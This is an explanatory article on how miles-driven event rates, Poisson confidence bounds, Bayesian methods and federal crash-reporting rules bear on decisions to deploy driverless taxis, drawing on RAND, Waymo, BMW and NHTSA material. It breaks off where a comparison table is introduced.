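# Miles-driven event rates as evidence for deploying driverless vehicles

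## Driverless systems, deployment decisions and event rates

A driverless vehicle is a road vehicle that a computer system drives, with nobody on board responsible for the driving. Several companies in the United States already run them as taxis, and others are testing them. Before a company deploys one among the public, it has to judge whether the system is safe enough. Much of the argument usually rests on an event rate, which is the number of events of a defined kind, such as collisions, divided by the miles driven.

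A developer has to make this judgement when it wants to remove safety drivers, the trained people who sit in test cars, watch the system and take over when necessary. In November 2026 the carmaker Lucid, the self-driving company Nuro and the ride-hailing company Uber reached this point. Nuro had begun road tests with safety drivers in December 2025, according to Future Transport News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*, and more than 100 Lucid Gravity SUVs later drove in San Francisco and Houston with safety drivers. Kothari, in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*, reported that the companies had started tests without safety drivers in four Bay Area cities and planned to sell rides there in the first quarter of 2027.

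The companies had most of a year of supervised driving as evidence, but no driverless miles in the Gravity. The cars in the new tests also had hardware and software upgrades that the earlier cars lacked. Some mismatch of this kind is normal, because a developer gathers evidence on one system under supervision and then has to decide whether to run a slightly different system without supervision.

### What "driverless" means

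Driver assistance and driverless operation require very different evidence, though they can look alike to a passenger. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind most of the vocabulary, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, while the person at the wheel still drives and watches the road. At Level 3, the system drives, and the person must take over on request. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a short guide from the US vehicle safety regulator, describes a Level 4 system as fully responsible for the driving within limited service areas, with no need for a human driver. A Level 5 system is not limited to particular areas.

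Driverless taxis are Level 4 systems. SAE defines driverless operation as driving on the road with the vehicle empty, or with occupants who are neither drivers nor ready to become drivers. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) adopts that definition for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, which calls this rider-only operation. Waymo's remote staff can give the system information and direction, but they do not steer, and the system performs the whole driving task.

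*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW validated a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams. It gives the example of a hypothetical lane-keeping aid that fails to keep the lane once every 1,000 hours. If a driver has hands on the wheel, that rate may be acceptable, and the developer can demonstrate it with ordinary road tests. Without a driver, nobody can bring the car back when it drifts out of its lane, so the tolerable failure rate is much lower and demonstrating it takes more driving.

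Every Level 4 system also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developer designed it to drive. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the stated domain and level together as a promise to the public about what the feature can do. The limits can be narrow. Electrek reported that Nuro's California permit for driverless tests covers two counties at up to 45 mph, day or night. Werling and colleagues outline a traffic-jam system that works on German highways at up to 60 km/h, including at night and in tunnels, and hands back control in rain and before construction sites.

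An event rate measures performance in the domain where the cars drove. A year of excellent results on 45 mph streets is weak evidence about freeways, where speeds are higher and the situations differ. Werling and colleagues point out that narrowing the domain can also make it harder to outperform human drivers, because they may have fewer accidents under the easier conditions too.

### Event rates and the severity ladder

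The calculation itself is simple:

event rate = number of events ÷ (miles driven ÷ 1,000,000)

Suppose a developer runs 100 test cars, each driving 100 miles a day for 200 days. The exposure, meaning the amount and kind of driving in which an event could have occurred, is 2 million miles. If the cars have 2 collisions, the collision rate is 1 per million miles.

A single rate for all collisions is of limited use because it combines scraped bumpers with deaths, so developers sort events by severity. The lowest category is minor contact that injures nobody. For collisions that cause injuries, crash researchers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). Werling and colleagues reduce the scale to three overlapping classes: any injury (grade 1 and up), severe or worse (3 and up) and fatal (5 and up). To show how a developer would set a target, they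 assume 750 slight injuries, 140 severe ones and 10 deaths in a billion hours of human driving. These figures are illustrative, not crash statistics. At an assumed average of 20 mph, a billion hours is 20 billion miles.

| Class of injury | Injuries in the example | Miles per injury | Expected number in 2 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 900 | about 22 million | 0.09 |
| Severe or fatal | 150 | about 133 million | 0.015 |
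| Fatal | 10 | 2 billion | 0.001 |

The problem is in the last column. If the test fleet were as dangerous as the human drivers in the example, its developer should expect 0.001 deaths in 2 million miles, and if it were ten times as dangerous, 0.01. In both cases the developer would almost certainly see no deaths, so a record without deaths hardly distinguishes a good system from a terrible one. The events that matter most are also the rarest, and a test programme would have to cover a very large number of miles to observe enough of them. Werling and colleagues call the attempt to prove safety by road testing alone the "Approval Trap".

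Developers can partly make up for the scarcity of data on serious crashes by learning from less severe events. Favarò and colleagues describe how researchers have used large collections of real crashes to relate injury severity to features such as the type of collision and how abruptly the vehicle's velocity changed. With such a model, a developer can assign a probability of injury to each minor or simulated collision and add up the probabilities. This assumes that a model based on crashes of human-driven cars also applies to driverless ones. A driverless system might have few minor collisions and still fail badly in some rare high-speed situation that human drivers handle well.

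### Four sources of evidence

Supervised test miles are usually the first evidence a developer has. They are driven on real roads among other road users, but with a safety driver whose job is to prevent the events that the developer would like to count. When the safety driver takes over, or the system gives up control, the result is a disengagement, and nobody observes what the system would have done next. A poor system can therefore have a good collision record if its safety driver is attentive.

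Driverless miles do not have this defect, because only the system and the traffic around it determine what happens. But a developer that has never operated without safety drivers has no driverless miles. A developer that has operated without safety drivers can use miles from earlier releases, where a release is a particular version of the software and hardware that the company has approved for a stated deployment. Those miles are only as relevant as the old release is similar to the new one.

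Re-simulated logs start from a recorded drive and change something in it. A counterfactual simulation of a disengagement reconstructs what would probably have happened if the safety driver had not intervened. The fleet with 2 collisions in 2 million miles might also have had 40 takeovers by safety drivers. If the simulation finds that 4 of those would have ended in a collision, the estimate rises from 1 collision per million miles to 3. The increase comes entirely from simulated collisions, so the estimate depends heavily on how accurate the reconstruction is. For instance, if a cyclist in the recording was reacting to the car braking, and the simulated car does not brake, the developer needs a model of what the cyclist would have done instead.

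In fully simulated traffic, the computer also generates the other road users. BMW's method, described by Werling and colleagues, first estimates how often each kind of hazardous scenario occurs and how its details vary, such as the speed of a car that cuts in. It then draws a large number of concrete cases from those distributions, runs the system through them and estimates the resulting injuries. A simulator can produce more near-disasters in a night than a test fleet encounters in years. But it cannot produce a kind of situation that nobody put into it, and Werling and colleagues admit that they know of no method that can be said to find every hazard.

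Developers mix these sources. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains that Waymo's predicted collision rate combines observed collisions with counterfactually simulated collisions and near-collisions, from both testing and past operations. A company's figure for "collisions per million miles" may therefore include simulated collisions, so it is worth checking how many actually occurred.

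### Prediction before, measurement after

An event rate can be a prediction or a measurement, and both are written the same way. At the time of the deployment decision, any event rate for the new driverless service is a prediction, however many real miles went into it. The developer is extrapolating from supervised driving to unsupervised driving, from older software to newer, and often from a small fleet to a much larger one. The service's event rate can be measured only after its cars have driven unsupervised.

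Favarò and colleagues complain that people often confuse estimates made before deployment with observations made after it. In their view, the observations eventually confirm, or fail to confirm, the estimates for a specific operational design domain. In the 2023 paper, they wrote that high confidence in measures such as collision counts would take a number of years to achieve. A company that waited for that confidence would never deploy, because the data come from deployment.

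In practice, developers and regulators start with small deployments and monitor the results. In July 2026, NHTSA cleared Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to charge for rides in vehicles without steering wheels once it secured state and local approval. The clearance covers up to 2,500 vehicles over two years while the company works to prove that the technology is safe, according to Funk (2026), in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*. If a safety prediction is wrong, such a cap limits how many people can be hurt before measurements are available, but it does not make the prediction more accurate.

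### Two standards of acceptability

A rate, predicted or measured, still has to be good enough, and developers use two standards for this.

The broader standard is the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity, and ISO 26262, the international standard for automotive electronics, defines a risk as unreasonable if society's valid moral concepts make it unacceptable in the given context. Some risk, called residual risk, always remains after a developer has applied its safety measures. The developer has to show that this risk is acceptable for every known source of harm, whether that is a blind spot in the sensors, a tendency to pass too close to cyclists or a stranger getting into the car. No single number can show all of this, so developers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for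 a stated use. Engadget's *Uber and Lucid's robotaxis will debut in the Bay Area in 2026* reported Uber's statement that Nuro would build a safety case for the Gravity taxis "across dozens of categories".

The other standard is that the system should do at least as well as human drivers, and here event rates come into their own. The event rate of human drivers serves as the human benchmark. Werling and colleagues use a version that engineers call a positive risk balance: switching the system on must reduce risk on average. They write the condition as

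k × (system's injury rate) < (human injury rate)

where k is a safety factor greater than 1, and they require it separately for any injury, for severe or fatal injury and for death. The separation is important, because a system could halve the number of scraped bumpers, improve its total and still kill more people. BMW's version counts only crashes that the automated car itself causes, leaving out those that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. Someone who wants to know how likely they are to get hurt in the car would want the others counted too.

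The weak point of the human comparison is its use of an average, which can hide a dangerous fault. Suppose the human benchmark is 4 collisions per million miles, so the imaginary fleet falls below it with an estimate of 3. Suppose also that the fleet's cars meet a freeway lane closed for construction 5 times per million miles, misread the closure in one case out of five, and hit something in half of those cases. Multiplying these figures, as Werling and colleagues do for each hazard scenario, gives 5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 collisions per million miles. The estimate of 3 already includes these collisions, so the average stays below the benchmark whether or not anyone fixes the fault. But every car in the fleet runs the same software, so a road worker behind the cones faces a one-in-five chance that any car reaching the closure will misread it.

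Waymo reports that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. California nevertheless barred the cars from freeways in November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then "temporarily restricted freeway operations", a spokesperson said in AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). According to the company, nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. If so, the incidents added miles but no collisions to Waymo's record, so its collision rate fell very slightly.

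Favarò and colleagues, on Waymo's safety staff, warned in 2023 that aggregate measures alone may miss poor performance in single scenarios. Waymo's approach therefore sets criteria for individual events as well as for rates. A system can also handle every scenario its developer thought to examine and still have a bad event rate because of situations that nobody examined.

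## How many miles a safety claim needs

The imaginary fleet described earlier had 2 collisions in 2 million miles. If its true rate is 1 collision per million miles, an identical fleet driving the same distance on the same streets would have about a 14% chance of no collisions and about a 5% chance of 5 or more. The developer sees only one outcome, so to claim anything about the true rate, it has to work out how much the count could have varied by chance.

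### The Poisson model and the clean record

The usual tool is the Poisson model, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen at random and at a steady average rate. If the true rate is λ events per mile and the cars drive n miles, the expected number of events is λn, and

probability of exactly k events = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k ÷ k!

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) list the model's assumptions in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a study of how carmakers might manage with less road testing. The model assumes that two events practically never happen at once, that the expected number of events is proportional to the miles driven, and that one event doesn't change the probability of another. Real driving violates all three assumptions to some degree, but the simple case has to come first.

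The easiest claim to derive is the one for a clean record. With k = 0 the formula shrinks to e^(−λn), the probability of driving n miles without an event. The developer wants a record so long that a system no better than the human benchmark would produce it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

So the developer needs about three times the distance that human drivers cover per event. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* uses the same rule of thumb. For a benchmark of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, it puts the requirement at about 300 million miles without a death.

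The best-known version of the calculation comes from RAND, an American policy research institute. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016, took the 32,719 people who died on US roads in 2013, divided by nearly 3 trillion miles, and got a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula then gives about 275 million miles without a death. (They treated each mile as a separate trial that either fails or does not, which at rates this low gives the same answer as the Poisson model.)

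After n miles without an event, the same formula gives 3 ÷ n as the 95% upper confidence bound on the event rate. If the model holds, this bound falls below the true rate in at most 5% of repetitions. A system at or above the human death rate would therefore rarely get through 275 million miles without a death, but getting through does not show that a system has a 95% chance of being safer than people.

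Requiring zero deaths also fails many systems that are safer than human drivers. A system that kills half as often as human drivers would fail 78% of the time, and one that kills a tenth as often would still fail about a quarter of the time. A developer can reduce this risk by planning a longer test that allows for some deaths. To allow one, it again sets the probability to 5%, this time for zero or one death combined, and the test then requires about 435 million miles. Allowing two requires about 578 million.

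A developer has to choose the test distance beforehand. Suppose it plans to stop at 275 million miles if nobody has died, but to continue to 435 million if one person has, and to pass the system if nobody else dies. A system exactly as deadly as human drivers then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

The 95% confidence level is also a convention. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. That level would require 64 million clean miles, and 99% confidence would require 422 million.

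### Estimating a rate and proving an improvement

A record with no events gives only an upper bound on the rate. Estimating the rate itself requires counting events, and the relative uncertainty of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the count. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 events, where 1.96 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean that covers 95% of a normal distribution. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would be expected over 8.8 billion miles.

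They then ask what it would take to show that a system is better than human drivers, when it really is 20% better. If H is the human rate and λ the system's true rate, the distance is

n = λ × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ (H − λ)²

Here z₁ is 1.645, for 95% confidence, and z₂ depends on statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real improvement. If z₂ is zero, the required distance is about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the better system about 43, which is roughly the highest count that still passes. The better system would therefore fail the test about half the time by chance, so the test's power is 50%. Raising the power to 80% requires a z₂ of 0.842 and 11.3 billion miles.

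Both figures, 5 billion and 11 billion miles, appear in the 2016 RAND report and in its journal version, *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). The summary table uses 11 billion. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, cites RAND for 5 billion. It quotes the figure correctly, but a better system has an even chance of failing a test of that length.

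Because the gap H − λ is squared, proving a small improvement takes a great many miles. For a system 5% better than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles. They also mention that regulators might accept a system shown to be at most slightly worse than people, expecting it to be better. If regulators tolerated a death rate up to 20% above the human one and the system's true rate was 20% below it, the gap would double and the required distance would fall to a quarter, about 2.8 billion miles.

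*Automated Driving System Safety* objects that RAND's formula, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for the 20% example, because Kalra and Paddock reserve the approximation for more than about 30 expected events and the test involves at least 43. It matters more for large improvements. For a system that kills 80% fewer people than human drivers do, the formula gives 177 million miles at 80% power, which is too low, because even a test with no deaths needs 275 million. The Poisson model instead gives about 578 million miles, with up to two deaths allowed. That is about a twentieth of the 11 billion miles needed in the 20% example. RAND's most quoted numbers are for a system only modestly better than human drivers, and a much better one could be shown to be safer in far fewer miles.

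### Why common events are informative sooner

All of these distances shrink in proportion as the event becomes more common. Kalra and Paddock repeat their calculations for injuries and for crashes of every kind, using the rates that people report:

| Human rate per 100 million miles | No events, 95% confidence | Rate to within 20% | Proof of a 20% improvement (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million miles | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
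| 77 injuries | 3.9 million miles | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 crashes | 1.6 million miles | 51 million | 65 million |

The imaginary fleet's record already supports a claim of this kind. If human drivers have 4 collisions per million miles, they would be expected to have 8 in the fleet's 2 million miles, and would have 2 or fewer by chance only about 1.4% of the time. The upper confidence bound for the fleet is 3.1 collisions per million miles, which is below the human benchmark. Adding the 4 simulated collisions brings the count to 6 and raises the bound to 5.9, so the claim fails, even though the estimate of 3 per million is still below the human rate.

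Waymo's public safety data page lists 8.6 million driverless miles in Atlanta up to June 2026. At the human crash rates Waymo uses for the city, drivers would have about 56 crashes with injuries and about 2 with serious injuries or deaths over that distance. Waymo's cars had about 7 crashes with injuries and none with serious injuries or deaths. Luck cannot plausibly explain having 7 injury crashes instead of 56. But average human drivers would have no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time, so the absence of serious crashes is weaker evidence than the low number of injury crashes.

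Automotive Fleet quoted Paddock in 2016 as saying that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. That is true for deaths, since human drivers would cause about 0.1 in that distance, but her own table shows that the claim is too strong for crashes in general.

A developer can learn a lot from minor crashes within months, but a good record on them does not prove a claim about deaths.

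### RAND's judgement after 271 million miles

Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. The fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year. It would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, 400 years to estimate the death rate to within 20%, and 518 years to drive the 11 billion miles. Google's project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. Kalra and Paddock concluded that proving safety this way before releasing the cars to consumers was an "impossible proposition".

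Ten years later, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) gave its pace in March as over 4 million miles a week, roughly ten times that of RAND's imaginary fleet, so it would have passed 275 million in early July. Nobody can repeat the sum for its American competitors. As IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out, companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. (IIHS is a safety research institute that insurers fund.)

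However, at least two fatal crashes involved Waymo's driverless cars in that period. In January 2025 an SUV ran at high speed into cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls it the first fatal crash to involve a fully driverless vehicle. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, landed in the path of another car and died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). A third death occurred in Dallas in August 2026, after the mileage cut-off. A car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

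Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles amount to 0.7 per 100 million miles, with an upper confidence bound of 2.3, so the true rate could be below RAND's human figure or twice as high. In both crashes, another road user hit the Waymo or the line of vehicles it was stopped in. Excluding such crashes, as BMW's standard would, lowers the upper bound to 1.1, but the human figure must then exclude them too. The comparison with RAND's figure is rough in any case, because RAND counted people killed on all American roads, while Waymo counts crashes, mostly on city streets. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not publish a separate rate for them.

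As for the longer distances, 4 million miles a week would still take more than 50 years to reach 11 billion.

RAND was too pessimistic about how soon a company could drive 275 million miles, but it still seems right that test driving can't prove a system safe before release. Waymo had no driverless miles when it first took the drivers out of its cars, so it had to make that decision on other grounds. It calls the mileage figures "retrospective validation" and says it judges a system's readiness through its safety case instead.

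The public is also exposed to risk while the miles accumulate. If a system is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, 3 deaths are expected over the 275 million miles needed to test it. If it is ten times as dangerous, 30 are expected, unless someone stops the service first. There is also a selection effect, because companies whose cars do badly tend to stop operating them before they reach such distances, and the records long enough to analyse come from the companies that continue.

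### Clusters, cities and software updates

The Poisson model assumes that events are independent, but cars that share software can fail together. In April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese operator Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. At the same average rate, such clustering makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. If fatal crashes always came in threes, there would be a third as many separate incidents, so a fleet would need three times as many miles without a fatal crash, about 825 million, to support the same claim.

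The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a drive as a series of moves between eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is going faster than 15 metres per second and whether it has to brake for a hazard. Accident risk in the model differs between operating conditions, so the rate for a whole trip depends on how much time the car spends in each. Similarly, Waymo's cars were in 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles. Each figure is based on more than 50 crashes, so the difference is probably real. If Waymo moved cars from Phoenix to Los Angeles, its overall rate would rise even if the cars drove just as well.

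The human death rate also changes over time. In the US it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so Kalra and Paddock warn that treating the human rate as a known constant makes their distances too short. Counting error in the human rate hardly matters, though. Waymo compared 34 of its own crashes over 71.1 million miles with a human benchmark, and varied the number of human miles behind the benchmark. Above 100 million human miles, the uncertainty of the comparison barely changed, because nearly all of it came from the 34 crashes. Choosing the right human drivers to compare with is harder than counting their crashes.

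Software updates are the biggest problem for the calculation. Kalra and Paddock warn in the journal version, but not in the report, that developers will improve their vehicles during a test that lasts years, and may then need still more miles because the technology has changed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter, and counts test miles toward a reliability claim only if the cars drove them with the same version of the software.

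Waymo pools all its driverless miles across releases, arguing that splitting them would reduce statistical power, that recent miles dominate the total anyway, and that safety researchers routinely pool data on automatic brakes even from different manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the effect Waymo's cars have had so far, but it does not help much in judging whether next month's release is safe. About 101 million of the 271 million miles date from the first half of 2026. If only those counted, even a record without deaths would give an upper confidence bound of about 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. A release that ran on the whole fleet for six weeks would collect about 24 million miles, and even with no deaths its upper bound would be more than ten times the human rate.

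One option is to model how the failure rate changes over time. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted software reliability growth models to 51 months of disengagements in Waymo's road tests. These models describe how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults. But any update can reverse the trend. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* therefore does not accept such a model's prediction alone and calls for some road testing of every version.

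### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculations so far leave out what the developer already knows about the system from design reviews, simulations and track tests. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge. An assessor uses it to choose a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible event rates, and then updates the prior as the vehicles drive more miles.

A prior has to give a probability for every possible rate, but the assessor's evidence usually supports only one or two statements. She might have grounds for 90% confidence that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, but none for how to distribute the remaining 10% among higher rates. A convenient guess about that distribution can make the final answer far too optimistic.

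Conservative Bayesian inference, the method Zhao and colleagues apply to driverless cars, removes the guess. It considers every prior that fits what the assessor can justify and uses the one that leads to the lowest confidence in the claim. For a record without events, that prior is easy to find. Call her target rate ε, her confidence in it θ, and the rate she wants to rule out p, here the human death rate. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, the worst value that still meets the target. It puts the rest just above p, where a system is too dangerous to accept but has the best chance of a clean record among all the unacceptable ones. Her confidence after n clean miles that the rate is no higher than p is then at least

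θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

With ε at a tenth of the human death rate, the number of clean miles she needs for 95% confidence depends heavily on where she starts:

| Confidence before driving that the rate meets the target | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |

A well-supported prior can thus reduce the required driving to less than a third of RAND's 275 million miles, while an assessor with an open mind needs slightly more than RAND's figure. If prior confidence is already 94%, the driving adds almost nothing because the argument for safety was nearly complete before testing began.

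After a death, the least favourable prior moves the favourable 90% of its probability towards a rate of zero, because a death is least likely with a nearly perfect system. The assessor therefore has to state a floor, a rate below which no real car could go. With a floor at a hundredth of the human rate, a single death raises the requirement from 76 million miles to about 496 million, more than the 435 million of the ordinary calculation.

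Whether this is a real saving depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues say that prior knowledge brings substantial advantages if the design allows strong expectations of safety before road testing. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), they extended the theorems and set out additional conditions for using them on autonomous vehicles. They also observed that machine learning rules out most of the established methods for gaining assurance, which makes road evidence more important. This weakens the method's main attraction, because a strong prior is hardest to justify for the systems that most need one. Popov and colleagues want the confidence to come from an approach that can be verified mathematically, or that at least needs no comparable amount of new driving data, so an impression among the engineers that the car drives well would not qualify.

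"Conservative" refers only to the choice of prior, so the data still have to be right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that records that omit the type of failure can lead even a cautious assessor to a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

### Enlarging the fleet in stages

Kalra and Paddock had recommended pilot studies and rules that adapt as evidence comes in, without saying how fast a pilot should grow. In 2022, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed a quantitative way to decide this, which Salako and Muhammad summarise. An operator enlarges its fleet step by step, using conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower bound on the probability of completing a limited stretch of future driving without a failure. Few cars are exposed to the risk while there is little evidence. As the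 fleet accumulates safe miles, the bound rises and justifies the next step.

A simplified example shows why this can work at mileages far below 275 million. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the system's own errors will never cause a fatal crash, but has no idea how high the fatal crash rate is if she is wrong. Before any driving, she has to allow for a 10% chance of a fatal crash in the first stage. After n miles without one, she can rule out the highest rates, because a system that bad would already have crashed. A system that is almost perfect would probably not crash in the next n miles either. The worst case is in between, at about 0.7 fatal crashes per n miles, so the chance of a fatal crash over the next n miles is at most 2.6%. If the operator drives a tenth as far in the next stage, the chance is at most 0.4%.

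These percentages are the same whether n is 1 million or 100 million. The limit on the next stage's risk depends on the stage's size relative to the clean record so far, so a small operator can start small and double repeatedly. A fixed cap, like NHTSA's for Zoox, does not grow with the record.

The first stage still rests entirely on the prior. The scheme also has a narrower aim than RAND's analysis, because it bounds the chance of trouble in the next stretch of driving and does not establish whether the system is safer than human drivers in the long run. It assumes that the cars in the next stage are the same as those that built up the record. Salako and Muhammad describe later work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that relaxes this assumption by carrying safe miles over from before a software change to after it. This requires the assessor to have grounds for believing that the change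 was an improvement.

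## What is counted as an event and as a mile

The calculations so far take the numbers of events and miles as given, but people decide which events and miles to count, and the smallest crashes involve the most decisions.

### One bump, from sensor log to statistic

Suppose a driverless taxi is waiting at a red light with a passenger inside when the car behind rolls into it at walking pace. The impact cracks the cover of a sensor. The passenger has a sore neck but does not go to hospital.

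A crash can be counted only if the company notices it. The car records the jolt, but a gentle bump may look much like a pothole in the data, so software has to flag it and a person has to check the video. In the US, the duty to report begins when the company has notice of a crash. The governing order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines notice so broadly that a passenger's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit is enough, even if the company has not verified it. Even so, a manufacturer with advanced data recording may report more crashes than one without it, according to NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

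A reviewer then decides whether the event was a crash, which the order defines as a physical impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The cracked cover counts as damage, so this event qualifies. The reviewer enters the highest injury severity that anyone alleges, here "minor", and writes a short account, which can influence later research. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from such accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact areas indicated that the automated vehicle struck the other. The model's answer matched in only 7 of these, because it tended to follow the operator's framing.

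One crash can produce several filings, because the company may send an updated version, and the manufacturer and the operator may both report if they know different things. Jang started with 3,773 filings on automated vehicles and removed old versions, duplicates, parking-lot incidents and other cases that did not belong, which left 2,450 crashes. Counting every filing as a crash would have overstated the total by more than half.

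Finally, the crash has to be assigned to published rates. Waymo sorts its federal crash reports into overlapping groups, and this bump would count as a crash with a reported injury, but not as one with an airbag deployment or a serious injury. If the passenger had not mentioned the sore neck, the bump would appear in none of the headline rates. It would also be excluded if the taxi had been legally parked, because Waymo takes its human benchmark from police records, which treat parked cars as fixed objects. For a similar reason, Waymo leaves out crashes that its car may have helped to cause without touching anything.

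### The federal reporting order

NHTSA issued the Standing General Order in 2021 and has amended it three times. It applies only to the companies it names, 106 of them in May 2026, which make or operate vehicles with automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) or Level 2 assistance. A company that fails to report fully, truthfully and on time can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

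The order covers a crash on a public road if an automated driving system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. This window includes crashes where the system hands control to a person at the last moment. The company must report the crash within five days if anyone died or went to hospital, if any vehicle in the crash struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, if an airbag deployed, or if a vehicle needed towing. It must report other crashes with property damage monthly if the damage will probably exceed $1,000, or if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something itself.

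The $1,000 threshold and its exceptions date from the amendment that took effect in June 2025. Before then, any injury or property damage was enough to require a report, according to Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), a law firm's summary. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, that it wanted to filter out many of the cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car, because minor "fender benders" are less likely to help its investigators. The amendment also ended one-day reports, most double reporting and the monthly form that companies had to file even when nothing had happened.

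The new wording seems to exempt some injury crashes. An injury triggers a five-day report only if someone goes to hospital or the crash meets another condition on that list, and the monthly category mentions only property damage. If the bump at the red light had caused $300 of damage, the order would apparently not require a report, even if someone had a sore neck. NHTSA and Waymo both write as if injury crashes were always reportable, which was true under the old threshold. Waymo may well still report such crashes, but a researcher cannot assume that every company does.

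In 2026 NHTSA declined to make companies report their mileage as well. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects, not one designed for comparing companies. Investigators can demand the mileage if they see a worrying pattern. This is a reasonable way to look for defects, but it gives the public event counts without the mileage needed to calculate rates, unless a company volunteers its mileage or a state requires it. California now requires it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

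### The same driving, a different rate

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a year and has 50 damaging contacts. In 20 of them, another car bumps one of the fleet's stationary taxis, injures nobody and does less than $1,000 of damage. The fleet reports 50 crashes under the old threshold, or 5 per million miles, and 30 under the new one, or 3 per million. The reported rate falls by 40% although the cars drive as before.

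This effect may appear in Waymo's data. Waymo (2025) combines federal files from before and after the amendment. In the current data, 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, which usually means a dent or a scratch. An older version of Waymo's page gave 45%. A threshold that excludes minor collisions would lower the share, but so could a different mix of cities or traffic.

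Counting every crash that involves a tow as severe can mislead, even though the definition sounds objective. Jang counted 1,052 severe crashes when an evident injury, an airbag deployment or any tow qualified, but 384 when a tow counted only if the truck took the other party's vehicle. A driverless taxi company sends a tow truck for any car that cannot resume driving by itself, however light the damage. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. NHTSA requires a five-day report for any crash that involves a tow, so a driverless fleet's share of these reports will include many crashes that a human driver would have driven away from.

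### Which events to count

The table compares events that a developer could count. The frequencies come from Waymo, IIHS, Consumer Watchdog and the literature review in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024). They cover different periods and places, so they show only rough proportions.

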